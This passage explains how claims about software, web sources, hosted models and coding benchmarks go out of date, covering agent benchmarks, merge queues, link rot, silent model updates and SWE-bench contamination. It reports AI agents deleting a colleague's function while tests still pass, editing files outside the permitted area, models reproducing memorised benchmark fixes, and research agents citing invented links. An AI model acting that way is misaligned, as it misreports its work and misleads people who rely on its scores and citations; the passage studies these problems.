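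### When the work changes under the agent

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*, tested much stronger agents on real software projects. The researchers let an agent work on a bug for a while, save its files, tools and conversation, and then have it continue twice from that saved state. In one continuation, something relevant to the task changes, such as a colleague editing a related file or the customer revising the request. The other continues without the change and gives a baseline for how well the agent would have done anyway.

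The benchmark has 120 changes in 12 groups of ten. Huang and colleagues introduced each change at nine points in the work, which gave 1,080 pairs for each of 17 systems. Every system did worse after a change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest scores, fell from 67.35% to 24.79%. Its paired success rate was 20.34%. This rate counts pairs in which both continuations succeeded, plus any in which the agent had correctly finished the task before the change was due.

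In one Django task, a colleague added a function that controls when two database operations may cancel each other out. The agent (here GPT-5.6 Sol) first used the new function, then deleted it while fixing the original bug. All 39 original tests still passed, because they were written before the function existed and didn't check for it.

On the changes involving stale evidence, all 17 systems had a paired success rate of zero, over 1,530 pairs. In the two of these cases that the researchers examined in detail, the code stayed the same, but the agent's source of information about its task began to return an old result. To succeed, the agent had to notice this, switch back to the current source, consult it before its first edit, fix the bug and check the source again after its last edit. It also had to leave files outside the permitted area unchanged. An agent that missed any one of these requirements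 failed the whole task.

This all-or-nothing scoring could explain a good part of the zero. In one of the two examined cases, GPT-5.6 Sol switched the source back and wrote a patch that passed the task's own check. It still failed because it never read from the restored source and had edited something outside the permitted area. The patch may well have been correct, but it had no current evidence behind it. The agent also failed both tasks in the continuation where nothing changed, so it would have lost those pairs whatever happened after the change.

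Strict scoring alone doesn't produce a zero, though. Under the same all-or-nothing rule, GPT-6 Astra had a paired success rate of 57.30% when a colleague changed code that its own work indirectly depended on. Huang and colleagues had also confirmed that every task was solvable with the tools the agent had. The zero is best read as meaning that no system both fixed the bug and followed the required procedure for checking its evidence, not that all the patches were wrong.

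The same caution applies to the overall fall, because after a change the agent had to pass additional checks, on recovery and on fresh observations, that the unchanged continuation did not require. In the 24 cases that the researchers examined closely, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20 after the change, and in nine of those its patch had passed the task's own check. Some of the nine failures were procedural, such as adding a test to a file that was off limits. Others were real defects, such as patched code in the log-collection program Fluentd that accepted a confirmation meant for a process that had already been replaced.

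Old context seems to be part of the problem here too. For five of the systems, the researchers first told the agent that something had changed, then gave it a fresh view of the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised paired success by 6 to 9 points, and in four of the five systems the largest gain came from removing the old conversation. This fits with Gao and colleagues' experiment, in which outdated reports did damage. Even with all three steps, paired success was still only between 11% and 18%.

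### Correct apart, wrong together

In *SWE-Shift* the agent can discover the change while it works, but when two agents work in parallel on separate copies of the code, neither sees the other's changes until somebody merges them. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example that could come from the currency shop. One agent adds a cache, so that the program does not have to look up every price in the database, and makes the existing update function clear the cached copy whenever a price changes. The other agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Each patch works by itself. After the merge, a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, but the program still shows 100 because the new function does not clear the cache.

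The version-control software that merges the patches gives no warning, because it only detects edits that clash in the text. These textual conflicts stop a merge, and they are common among agents. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) reports that 79.4% of agents' pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) overlapped in time with others. Trial merges of 747 pairs produced textual conflicts in 19.8% of cases when the same agent product had made both changes and in 41.7% when different products had. The study did not measure how many of the merges without textual conflicts broke the program.

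Xia and colleagues tried to measure this in two experiments, with very different results. They first had agents redo 417 pairs of real changes to Django, and in only one of 834 runs, the combined code failed a test that each patch had passed alone. They then had agents write code that called existing Django functions, while a scripted patch renamed those functions, gave them an extra required argument or changed what they returned. This time the combined code failed such tests in 105 of 108 runs (97%). A short message describing the other patch prevented the failure in 89 of 108 runs.

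Neither number estimates how often this happens in practice. The researchers designed the scripted changes to break things and required the agents to call the affected functions. The real changes had all been through review, where people may already have removed any incompatibility, and the researchers excluded pairs with text conflicts. An early version of the analysis found many more failures among the real pairs because it ran each patch alone against only its own tests, but ran the merged code against both sets. It therefore counted failures that some patches caused in the other task's tests even without the merge.

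### Breakage and the age of a change

*Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) reports measurements from ordinary work on Uber's iPhone and Android apps, though it predates coding agents. It measured how far each change had fallen behind the mainline, the shared version of the code, by the time its developer submitted it. Changes that were one to ten hours behind had a 10% to 20% chance of breaking the mainline, and the chance rose the further behind they were. Those changes may also have been larger or harder, so the delay may not be the whole cause. Even so, a test result from the morning was not very safe evidence about the code that afternoon.

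They also counted conflicts in which the earlier changes work together and the new change works by itself, but the combination fails. Testing each change separately cannot reveal these conflicts. The probability of one was about 5% for two simultaneous changes to the same part of the code, and about 40% for 16. Before one app launch, developers merged hundreds of changes within minutes. Each had passed its tests, but together they made the app much slower, and engineers spent hours working out which ones were responsible. In one week, the iPhone mainline passed all its checks only 52% of the time.

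### Merge queues

Uber used a merge queue, which tests each change in the combination that will exist after the merge. GitHub, a widely used code-hosting service, also offers one. *Managing a merge queue* explains that when a developer adds change 1 to the queue, GitHub creates a temporary copy of the mainline with change 1 and runs the required checks on it. For change 2, it creates another copy with both changes. If both copies pass, GitHub merges both changes. If the copy with change 1 fails, GitHub removes change 1 from the queue, builds a new copy with only change 2 and tests again. A merge queue would test the shop's two price patches together before any customer saw the result.

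Testing changes in a queue takes time and computing power. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 changes arrive each day and each test run takes 30 minutes, testing them one at a time would keep the last change waiting for more than 20 days. Testing in parallel is faster, but nobody knows in advance which of the earlier changes will pass. Covering every possibility takes 2ⁿ − 1 test runs for *n* changes, which is 7 for three changes and 1,023 for ten. Uber's system, SubmitQueue, therefore predicts which changes will succeed and tests the most likely combinations first. It also identifies changes that cannot affect each other and tests them independently.

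Wrong predictions waste work. Six years later, *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that SubmitQueue had been abandoning 40% to 65% of its builds before they finished. Small changes also got stuck behind large ones. The engineers improved the predictions, stopped running unlikely combinations and made more use of a rule that lets a small change overtake a slow one if the small change gets the same result with or without the slow one. Use of the testing system fell by about 53%, and the 95th-percentile waiting time fell by 37%.

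Flaky tests are another problem, since a chance failure can remove a good change from the queue and force GitHub to retest the changes behind it. Administrators can relax the rule so that a group of changes is merged if the last combination passes, even if an earlier one failed. The final code has then passed its checks, but an intermediate version may really be broken, which matters if somebody later wants to go back to it.

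The merge queue can also fail. GitHub (2026) reported that on 23 April a fault in its merge queue affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories. When the queue merged several changes as a group using one method, later merges silently undid earlier ones. GitHub had lost no data, but it could not safely repair every project automatically. A developer at an affected project might have had a passing test log and a completed merge for a fix that was no longer in the mainline.

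### Approvals that lapse

A reviewer's approval is also evidence about only one version of the code. If the author adds something after the approval, nobody has reviewed the addition. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that bugs can reach the mainline unreviewed, and that an attacker could wait for the approval and then add dangerous code just before the merge.

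According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, projects can choose to have GitHub dismiss out-of-date approvals automatically. GitHub records the edits that the reviewer approved. If those edits change, because the author adds a commit or for another reason, GitHub marks the approval as stale and blocks the merge until somebody approves again. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced that an approval would also lapse if the merge base changes after the review. The merge base is the most recent version that the proposal and the mainline share, and so the starting point from which a reader sees the edits.

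This is the simplest form of invalidation. Correcting a typo in a comment cancels an approval just as rewriting the rounding rule does. On a large change with several reviewers, each small correction can mean asking all of them again. GitHub also lets projects keep earlier approvals valid as long as someone other than the person who made the latest edits approves those edits. This saves work, but the other reviewers' approvals then count towards code they have never seen. GitHub considers full dismissal safer for projects that worry about someone hijacking an approved change.

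The rule also misses some changes that matter, because it covers only the proposed edits, not everything they rely on. Suppose a reviewer approves the shop's bulk-update function, and the cache reaches the mainline an hour later. The approval would probably stand, since the cache doesn't alter any line of the proposal. A merge queue would run the tests on the combined code, but it would catch the wrong price only if a test read a price, changed it in bulk and read it again.

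## Web sources and hosted models that disappear or change

The shop can see every edit to its own code, but its claims also depend on things it doesn't control. The government can rewrite the web page with the rounding rule at any time. If the shop uses another company's language model, say to approve or decline refund requests, that company decides when the model changes. Either change can make the shop's evidence out of date without altering any of its files.

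### Link rot and content drift

A cited web page may vanish, which researchers call link rot, or its text may change while the address keeps working, which they call content drift. Readers notice link rot because they get an error message. With content drift, they see an ordinary page and cannot tell whether it still matches the one the author cited, as Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) point out in *Scholarly Context Adrift*.

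Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) measured link rot in a sample of almost a million web pages that existed at some point between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, a quarter of them were gone. The share was 38% for pages from 2013, about 20% for pages from 2021 and 8% for pages from 2023. Many pages therefore seem to disappear within their first two years.

A document with many links is likely to lose at least one of them. Pew found that 11% of the reference links on Wikipedia were dead, but 54% of the pages had at least one. If links failed independently at that rate, a report with 20 links would have about a 90% chance of containing a dead one.

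Pew counted a page as gone only if it returned a definite error, so a page with completely different text still counted as accessible. For *Perma* (2014), researchers checked by hand whether links in legal writing still led to the cited material. Of 555 links in US Supreme Court opinions, 353 opened without an error, but only 277 led to the cited material. Half of the links had therefore lost their source, and a program that looked only for errors would have missed 76 of those losses. Most of the 76 were missing pages. In 32 cases the link redirected to another page, and in 29 the site displayed an error message that its server had labelled as a normal page. The researchers attributed only five cases to updated text.

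*Perma* also reports that more than 70% of the links in three Harvard law journals no longer produced the cited material. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers sampled each type of error separately, so broken links are over-represented in the pooled data. Weighting each type by its real share gives a loss of about 55% to 62%, depending on the journal.

To measure content drift, Jones and colleagues needed to know what a page contained when it was cited. They took about a million links from scientific articles published between 1997 and 2012, and searched 19 web archives for a copy of each page from just before the article came out and another from just after. If the two copies were almost the same, they assumed that the author had seen that text. They found such matching copies for about 30% of the links. When they compared these copies with the live web, the text had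 changed for more than 75% of those links.

The two studies measured different things, so this result can be consistent with the five updates among 353 Supreme Court links. The legal researchers checked whether the cited material was still there. Jones and colleagues compared the text of whole pages, so a page could count as changed even if the cited sentence had stayed the same. If the government adds a news item above the rounding rule, the page has changed, but it still supports the shop's claim. The 75% is therefore a better guide to how often someone would need to recheck a page than to how often a claim has lost its support.

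### Links cited by AI research tools

AI research tools write reports with links to web sources, and some of those links never worked. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten models and agents and found that between 5% and 18% did not open. They then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. If the archive held a copy, they concluded that the page had existed and vanished; otherwise, they counted the address as invented.

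For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of links were dead, and about two thirds of those had an archived copy. For Google's, 18.5% were dead, and most of those had no archived copy. An archived copy can replace a vanished page, but every sentence that relied on an invented address needs a new source, because that address never supported anything.

The split between vanished and invented pages is only approximate, because the method treats a real page as invented if nobody archived it. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* found that, of 5.4 million addresses Pew had collected, 56% were live and archived and 18% were live but not archived. About a quarter of the live pages would therefore have counted as invented if they had disappeared. Pages cited by AI tools may be archived more often. Gaps in the archive can hardly explain the results for four of OpenAI's search models, though,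 because none of their dead links had an archived copy.

These models are now old, and a simple check removed most of the dead links. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing web addresses, the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool could not determine whether the page existed for 10% to 20% of the links, often because the site blocked automated visitors or charged for access. It also did not check whether the pages that opened supported the sentences citing them.

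### Copies and fingerprints

An archived copy preserves what a page contained on a certain date, so a reader can still judge years later whether it supported the claim. The safest time to make the copy is when the page is cited. Harvard's Perma.cc service does this for legal authors by saving the page, returning a permanent link and storing copies at several libraries. A general archive may not have saved the page. According to the Internet Archive, the Wayback Machine reduces the inaccessible share of the web addresses Pew sampled from about one in four to one in ten. That may overstate how well ordinary archiving works, because the Wayback Machine has taken in recent data from the same collection that Pew sampled. The Internet Archive also didn't check whether the saved pages had the right content.

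A copy cannot show that a page is still current. If the government changes the rounding rule in April, the shop's copy from March will still be readable but will support the wrong answer.

A fingerprint shows only whether today's page is exactly the same as the earlier one. It doesn't preserve any of the text, so it can't show what changed, and a new advertisement alters it just as a new rule does. The shop could avoid such false alarms by fingerprinting only the relevant paragraph, as long as it records exactly which text it used.

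The copy lets the shop see what has changed on the page, and a fingerprint stored somewhere else shows that nobody has edited the copy. Neither can show that the page was right. If the page disappears and the shop kept only the fingerprint, nobody can inspect the support for the shop's claim.

### Hosted models under an unchanged name

A hosted model runs on a provider's computers. Customers use it by sending requests, with the model's name, to an address called an endpoint. They have no copy of the model to fingerprint. The provider may change something without changing the name or telling anyone, announce a successor and move customers to it, or retire the model so that requests to it fail.

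*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider has not disclosed. The model itself can stay the same. The provider might edit the hidden instructions that accompany every request, adjust a safety filter, or send some requests to a different model.

A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. From May 2024, DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions, and recorded upgrades in its public changelog. Such a name is an alias for whichever version is current. A name that includes a date is supposed to refer to one fixed version, so it is the better choice for anyone who wants to rely on a test result.

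Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers. All offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two published a central list showing which version each alias referred to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety evaluation. A customer would have to trust the provider on this, though that does not mean the providers were swapping models.

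In the best-known early study of changing models, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023 and again in June. They found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code, as Facchini (2026) recounts in *Auditing a Moving Target*. They compared openly different versions, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, so the study is weaker evidence of silent change than it may seem. It does show that "GPT-4" was too vague a label for a test result.

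Facchini's own experiment covers a longer period. Language models read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest, and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The first round, in September 2025, used four models. A year later, providers had retired two of them and withdrawn another from the service Facchini was using. The fourth was still available under the same name and still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the premium had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. An audit based on the first round would still have been right about the direction of the bias but wrong about its size. Facchini could measure the difference from outside but could not see what, if anything, the provider had changed.

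### Detecting a change from outside

Repeating a full audit every week would be expensive, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found a much cheaper warning signal in a language model's token probabilities. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible token. About 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, return the logarithms of some of these probabilities on request.

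The researchers sent the single letter "x" over and over and asked for one token in reply. The probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because other customers' requests affect the calculation. The test therefore compares averages. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the average log probabilities of token *i* in an earlier and a later batch of requests, and *n* is the number of tokens, the difference between the batches is

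*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|.

For continuous monitoring, they raised an alarm only if *S* was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

Researchers monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months and recorded 37 suspected changes. The rate ranged from more than two suspected changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI. The researchers also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

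Of the 37 changes, 34 involved open-weight models, which anyone can download. The published files are relatively stable, but a hosting company can still change how it runs them. An alarm also doesn't show that a change is important, so somebody still has to run the real tests to find out whether a claim is affected. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider converts tokens into text.

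Most endpoints do not return probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get around this by searching for prompts with two almost equally likely first words. At temperature zero, even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which the same word comes first every time. If the tie is exact and the replies are independent, an unchanged model gives the same word three times in a row with probability

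2 × (½)³ = ¼.

The probability that this happens on all five such prompts is (¼)⁵, or about one in 1,000. Fifteen very short requests can therefore provide strong evidence of a change.

The researchers sent requests like these to 53 endpoints every day for 23 days, and eight showed a lasting change. One change matched a public announcement that Together AI, a hosting company, had redirected requests for one of Mistral's models to a different one with twice as many parameters. A customer who didn't read the changelog would have kept using the old name. The other seven changes were not directly confirmed.

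*You've Changed* (2025) proposes comparing samples of text that a model generates at different times. One advantage is that a company can use text its product already generates.

### Faults between the user and the model

A changed result does not prove that the model has changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used GPT-4o as the evaluator. The effect under study appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 but was exactly zero in all eight June runs, although the researchers had confirmed that the procedure and the dated model name were the same. They call a silent model update the only plausible explanation. That may be right, but OpenAI has not confirmed it, and a fault in the software that sends the requests could also produce exactly zero every time.

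Such faults happen and can be very hard to spot. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, tested whether language models can estimate a child's age from a recording. A service might use such estimates to decide who needs extra protection. For 28 children aged 5 to 10, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an average age of 36.8 years, while the true average was 7.4. The model's explanations described the children as having the resonant pitch of mature adult voices.

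No usable recording had reached the model. The researchers were using Google's client library, code that prepares requests and sends them to the provider. The library has to convert audio into plain characters before sending it, and this version did so twice. Each conversion makes the data a third longer, so one recording that should have been 354,060 characters long was 472,080. The model received unreadable strings and still gave an age for 70 of 84 clips. With a newer version of the library, its estimate for one seven-year-old fell from 48 to 7.

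Stewart and colleagues spent months looking for the cause. They changed the sampling rate and added background noise, but these tests all used the same broken library. They confirmed the fault by capturing and decoding the outgoing requests. If they had instead repeated the study after a routine library upgrade, the improvement could easily have looked like a silent update to Gemini.

During the same project, in May 2026, OpenAI retired one of the other models, GPT-4o Audio Preview, and replaced it with gpt-audio. The old model had refused most questions about these recordings. The new one was asked 924 times whether a speaker was over 13 and 924 times whether a speaker was over 18, and it refused every time. When asked for an age, it sometimes requested the clip that the researchers had just sent, so they could not rule out another transmission fault.

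The error rate of a product that relied on this check would then depend entirely on how the product treated refusals. If it treated everyone without an answer as an adult, it would get every child wrong. If it treated them as children, it would mistake no children for adults, which would look perfect on a safety report even though the model had not recognised a single child.

Stewart and colleagues recommend that a safety claim name the endpoint and the test date, and that companies repeat the test on a schedule. They also want researchers to report library versions, because the evidence covers the whole path from the recording to the answer. An accurate description of the system tested in their corrected results would be "Gemini 2.5 Flash, called through version 2.0.0 of Google's library in late June 2026".

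### Replacement by a recommended successor

If a provider announces a replacement in advance, customers have time to test it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that they run their own checks on every update and adopt it only if it passes. This works as long as customers can choose when to switch. They can't delay a silent update, and they may have little time to test an announced one. Facchini found that providers' documents promised between zero and six months' notice, and that the provider had not kept to its notice period in either of the two cases that could be checked.

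A successor model may behave differently even when the provider recommends it. Groq, a hosting company, recommended that users of Llama 3.3 70B move to GPT-OSS 120B. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, compared the two models' decisions on 50 cases that each called for approval or refusal. The decisions differed in 19 cases (38%; 95% confidence interval 26% to 52%). In 18 of the 19, an approval became a refusal, and total approvals fell from 23 to 6. If the shop made the same switch for its refund requests, many customers might get a different answer.

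Chance is unlikely to explain much of this, because each model decided every case three times and its answers rarely varied. But GPT-OSS could use up to 900 tokens per answer and ran with a low level of reasoning, while Llama was limited to 120 tokens and had no reasoning setting. Some of the reversals may come from the extra room to reason rather than from the change of model.

The comparison was also not the one originally planned. Siddiqui had compared smaller and larger models within the same family, and Ku later re-paired the stored answers to match Groq's recommendations. On Groq's other recommended path, 32 of 50 decisions changed, but the old model had approved 49 of those 50 cases, so almost any stricter model would have reversed many of them. The 38% figure is a good reason to test a successor before relying on it, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much successors differ in general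 or show which model's decisions were better.

Some findings carry over to newer models. In Facchini's experiment, the successors of retired models still favoured founders from elite universities, though the size of the effect differed, and in one case the bias affected whether the model invested rather than how much. An old audit can therefore suggest what to test in the new model, even though its numbers no longer apply.

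### Retirement and record-keeping

Ku and Siddiqui also report that 22 models from three providers lasted a median of 16.45 months between release and retirement, with a range of about 4 to 40 months. Five of the 22 lasted two years or more. These figures may underestimate how long a new model will last, because the sample leaves out models that are still in service and have no retirement date.

A model retired on one service may still be available on another. Anthropic stopped offering Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on its own services on 19 February 2026, but Google Cloud set later retirement dates for the same models. A record should therefore name the hosting service as well as the model. Anthropic keeps the weights of its retired models, so a model can still exist when customers can no longer use it.

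Ku and Siddiqui contrast these lifespans with the record-keeping periods in the European Union's AI Act. Article 18 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, to keep technical documentation and certain other documents for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 19 requires the provider to keep automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months. Neither article requires anyone to keep the model available. A company could comply fully and still spend eight or nine of the ten years keeping documents about a model that nobody can run.

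Such documents are useful for some questions. If a customer disputes a refund decision after three years, a good log can show which version of the model was used, what information it received and what it decided, but not whether it would have decided differently if the customer had lived in another country. Finding that out requires changing the country and running the same model again, since running its successor would only show what the successor does.

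The model's written explanation is not a reliable substitute either. In one of Siddiqui's experiments, the wording of the reasons changed between repeated attempts for 40 of 100 combinations of model and case, and in 38 of those 40 the decision stayed the same. Different wording can express the same reason, so the explanations weren't necessarily wrong, but the changes make a single stored explanation weak evidence of why the model decided as it did.

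Ku and Siddiqui suggest anticipating a later reviewer's questions, testing them while the model is still available, and keeping all the raw answers. This may take more runs than people expect. If a model gives the same decision 30 times out of 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate of deviation is still about 11%. Getting it below 2.4% takes 157 identical decisions, assuming the runs are independent.

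No set of tests can cover every question that might come up in a later dispute, and answering the ones it misses requires the model itself. A provider could agree to preserve the model and give reviewers access, or a customer could download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. The customer then decides when the model changes, but also has to keep the software and hardware needed to run it.

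## Benchmark scores and capability claims that go out of date

A model's benchmark scores can lose their meaning even if somebody keeps an exact copy of the model. Suppose the shop chose its coding agent because the underlying model scored 80% on SWE-bench Verified. If the model saw some of the benchmark's answers in training, which is called contamination, part of that score reflects memory and is a poor guide to how the agent will handle the shop's own bugs. If the benchmark's tests reject good patches or accept bad ones, the score never accurately measured the share of those bugs the model fixes, but the shop finds out only when somebody inspects the tasks. If a much better model comes out next month, the score is still correct for the old model but misleading about what agents can do now.

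A contaminated benchmark needs new tasks, faulty tasks need repair and regrading, and a new model needs a new run. SWE-bench and its successors ran into all three problems in just over two years.

### How OpenAI screened the tasks

Each SWE-bench task comes from a bug report or request that an open-source project's developers have already resolved. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix. The grader then runs hidden tests, most of which come from the developers' pull request. Some of the hidden tests failed before the fix and must now pass, while others passed before and must still pass.

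Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). In one, a user of the scikit-learn library reports that a setting has no effect. The hidden test requires a warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model isn't given.

OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench. Three people rated each task, and a single serious objection was enough to remove it. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. In August 2024 OpenAI released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one, partly because the new selection contained more easy tasks. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen material from the public projects the tasks came from.

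### Faults that were there from the start

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

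- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on a particular way of writing the solution. One task from the pylint project has tests that import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. A correct patch that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not request. A task from the SymPy project describes one bug, but the original pull request fixed three and the tests cover them all.
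- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The tasks already had these faults in 2024, but the earlier reviewers missed them. The faults mattered more in 2026 because the models had solved most of the sound tasks, so faulty tasks caused a larger share of the remaining failures.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a model often failed them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) converts it to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true number is probably higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, and a task that models solve reliably can still have tests that are too weak. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had already found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests. Their additional tests showed that 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks were wrong. These findings, together with their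 corrections to the program that reads the test logs, affected 24.4% of leaderboard entries.

When tests are too strict in some places and too lenient in others, the errors can cancel out in the average pass rate and go unnoticed. *CodeAssay* (2026) reports that repairing 135 programming tasks and regrading the same 1,890 stored programs changed the verdict for 170 of them (9.0%). Of these, 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the overall pass rate moved by only about 0.2 percentage points.

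### Evidence of memorised answers

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require an "edit_only" parameter that is not in the task description. During the task, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. Knowledge of a library's history is useful in ordinary programming, but here it gave the model a requirement it could not have found in the description.

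OpenAI then used GPT-5 to try to extract memorised material from three other models. For each task, GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, official fix and tests, and had 15 turns to vary its questions. A judge model rated how much the target revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the target too much information, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

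| Model | What the prompt contained | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The task's identifier and part of a sentence from its description | The exact fix to Django's login code, including a condition on the password that the prompt did not mention |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The identifier and a short description of the change | The file, the function, the changed lines and a code comment, word for word, from the Astropy project |
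| Gemini 3 Flash | The identifier only | Details of the description and the fix to Django's username rule, with the correct line numbers |

The Gemini example is the most convincing, because nobody could work out a fix from an identifier. The GPT-5.2 prompt contained most of the bug report, so a good programmer could have guessed part of the answer. All three examples are strong evidence that the models had seen these tasks, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks were affected. It also wrote that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen but gave no figures, so the evidence doesn't show how many points contamination added to any model's score.

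OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* pointed to a possible strategic motive, since calling a benchmark contaminated casts doubt on rivals' scores. But OpenAI also implicated its own model. Not everyone followed the advice, and in October 2026 *TestJack* still called SWE-bench Verified the de facto standard for evaluating coding agents.

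Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the idea that public data makes a benchmark invalid. Press (2026) argues that scores on such benchmarks start near 0%, which would not happen if models had memorised the answers. This is a reasonable point about early models, which did badly even though the fixes were already public. It is less convincing for later models, which may have trained on the benchmark itself and on years of discussion about it.

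In an April 2026 comment on the Hacker News thread *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, Press put the top score at 93.9% and called the benchmark saturated. If the 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit found faulty were truly impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. A model that scored 93.9% must have passed at least 51 of them. The score alone doesn't show whether the model remembered the answers, guessed the unstated requirements, or benefited from tasks that were difficult but not impossible.

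### Tasks from before and after the training cutoff

Researchers can estimate how much contamination raises a model's score by comparing its results on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. The model cannot have learned a solution in training if the solution first appeared after that date, so a much higher score on the older tasks is a warning sign of contamination. This comparison works best with benchmarks that record when each problem appeared, such as LiveCodeBench, which Ganhotra (2026) discusses in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

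The newer tasks may simply be harder, however. One way to allow for this is to test an older model whose cutoff comes before both groups. In an invented example, a model solves 80 of 100 tasks from before its cutoff and 60 of 100 from after it. The older model, which cannot have seen either group, solves 45 and 37. The part of the gap that difficulty does not explain is

(80 − 60) − (45 − 37) = 12 percentage points.

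This estimate assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which may not be true. It is also imprecise. If all the results are independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to 30, so the apparent contamination could be due to chance. Narrowing the interval enough to exclude zero would take about 235 tasks in each group. The tasks also need to be new in substance, because a recent problem may closely resemble an old one.

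Researchers with access to a model's training data can compare it directly with the benchmark. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, which found that, on two older sets of programming exercises, models did better on the exercises most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones. The gap was between 32% and 62.5%. Exercises that resemble a lot of other code may also be easier, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

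*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) describes a similar check for overlap between a benchmark's test tasks and its other files. The check breaks each text into overlapping sequences of five tokens, then divides the number of sequences two texts share by the number that occur in either. The auditors also searched the web for 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the identifier and a distinctive phrase from each. They treated any match as a lead and read the original source to confirm it. A solution on the web may never have entered a model's training data, and the search could miss a copy with different wording.

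### OpenAI recommends and abandons SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public*, its 731 public tasks come from projects with strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. Scale AI expected this to discourage companies from training on the code. When OpenAI probed for contamination, it found less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

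The tasks had other problems. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published a day after the recommendation, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, with analysis by Claude. Many tests barely checked the requested feature. One task is to allow registration without an email address, but its tests always supply one. Another task's tests require a wrong answer, because flipt's developers had accidentally made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark used their tests from before they fixed this. A commenter later reported auditing the whole set and finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

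The recommendation still had influence. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track the benchmark on its dashboard, partly because developers were moving to it. Ganhotra recounts that by April, OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 reported a SWE-bench Pro score with a footnote about evidence of memorisation.

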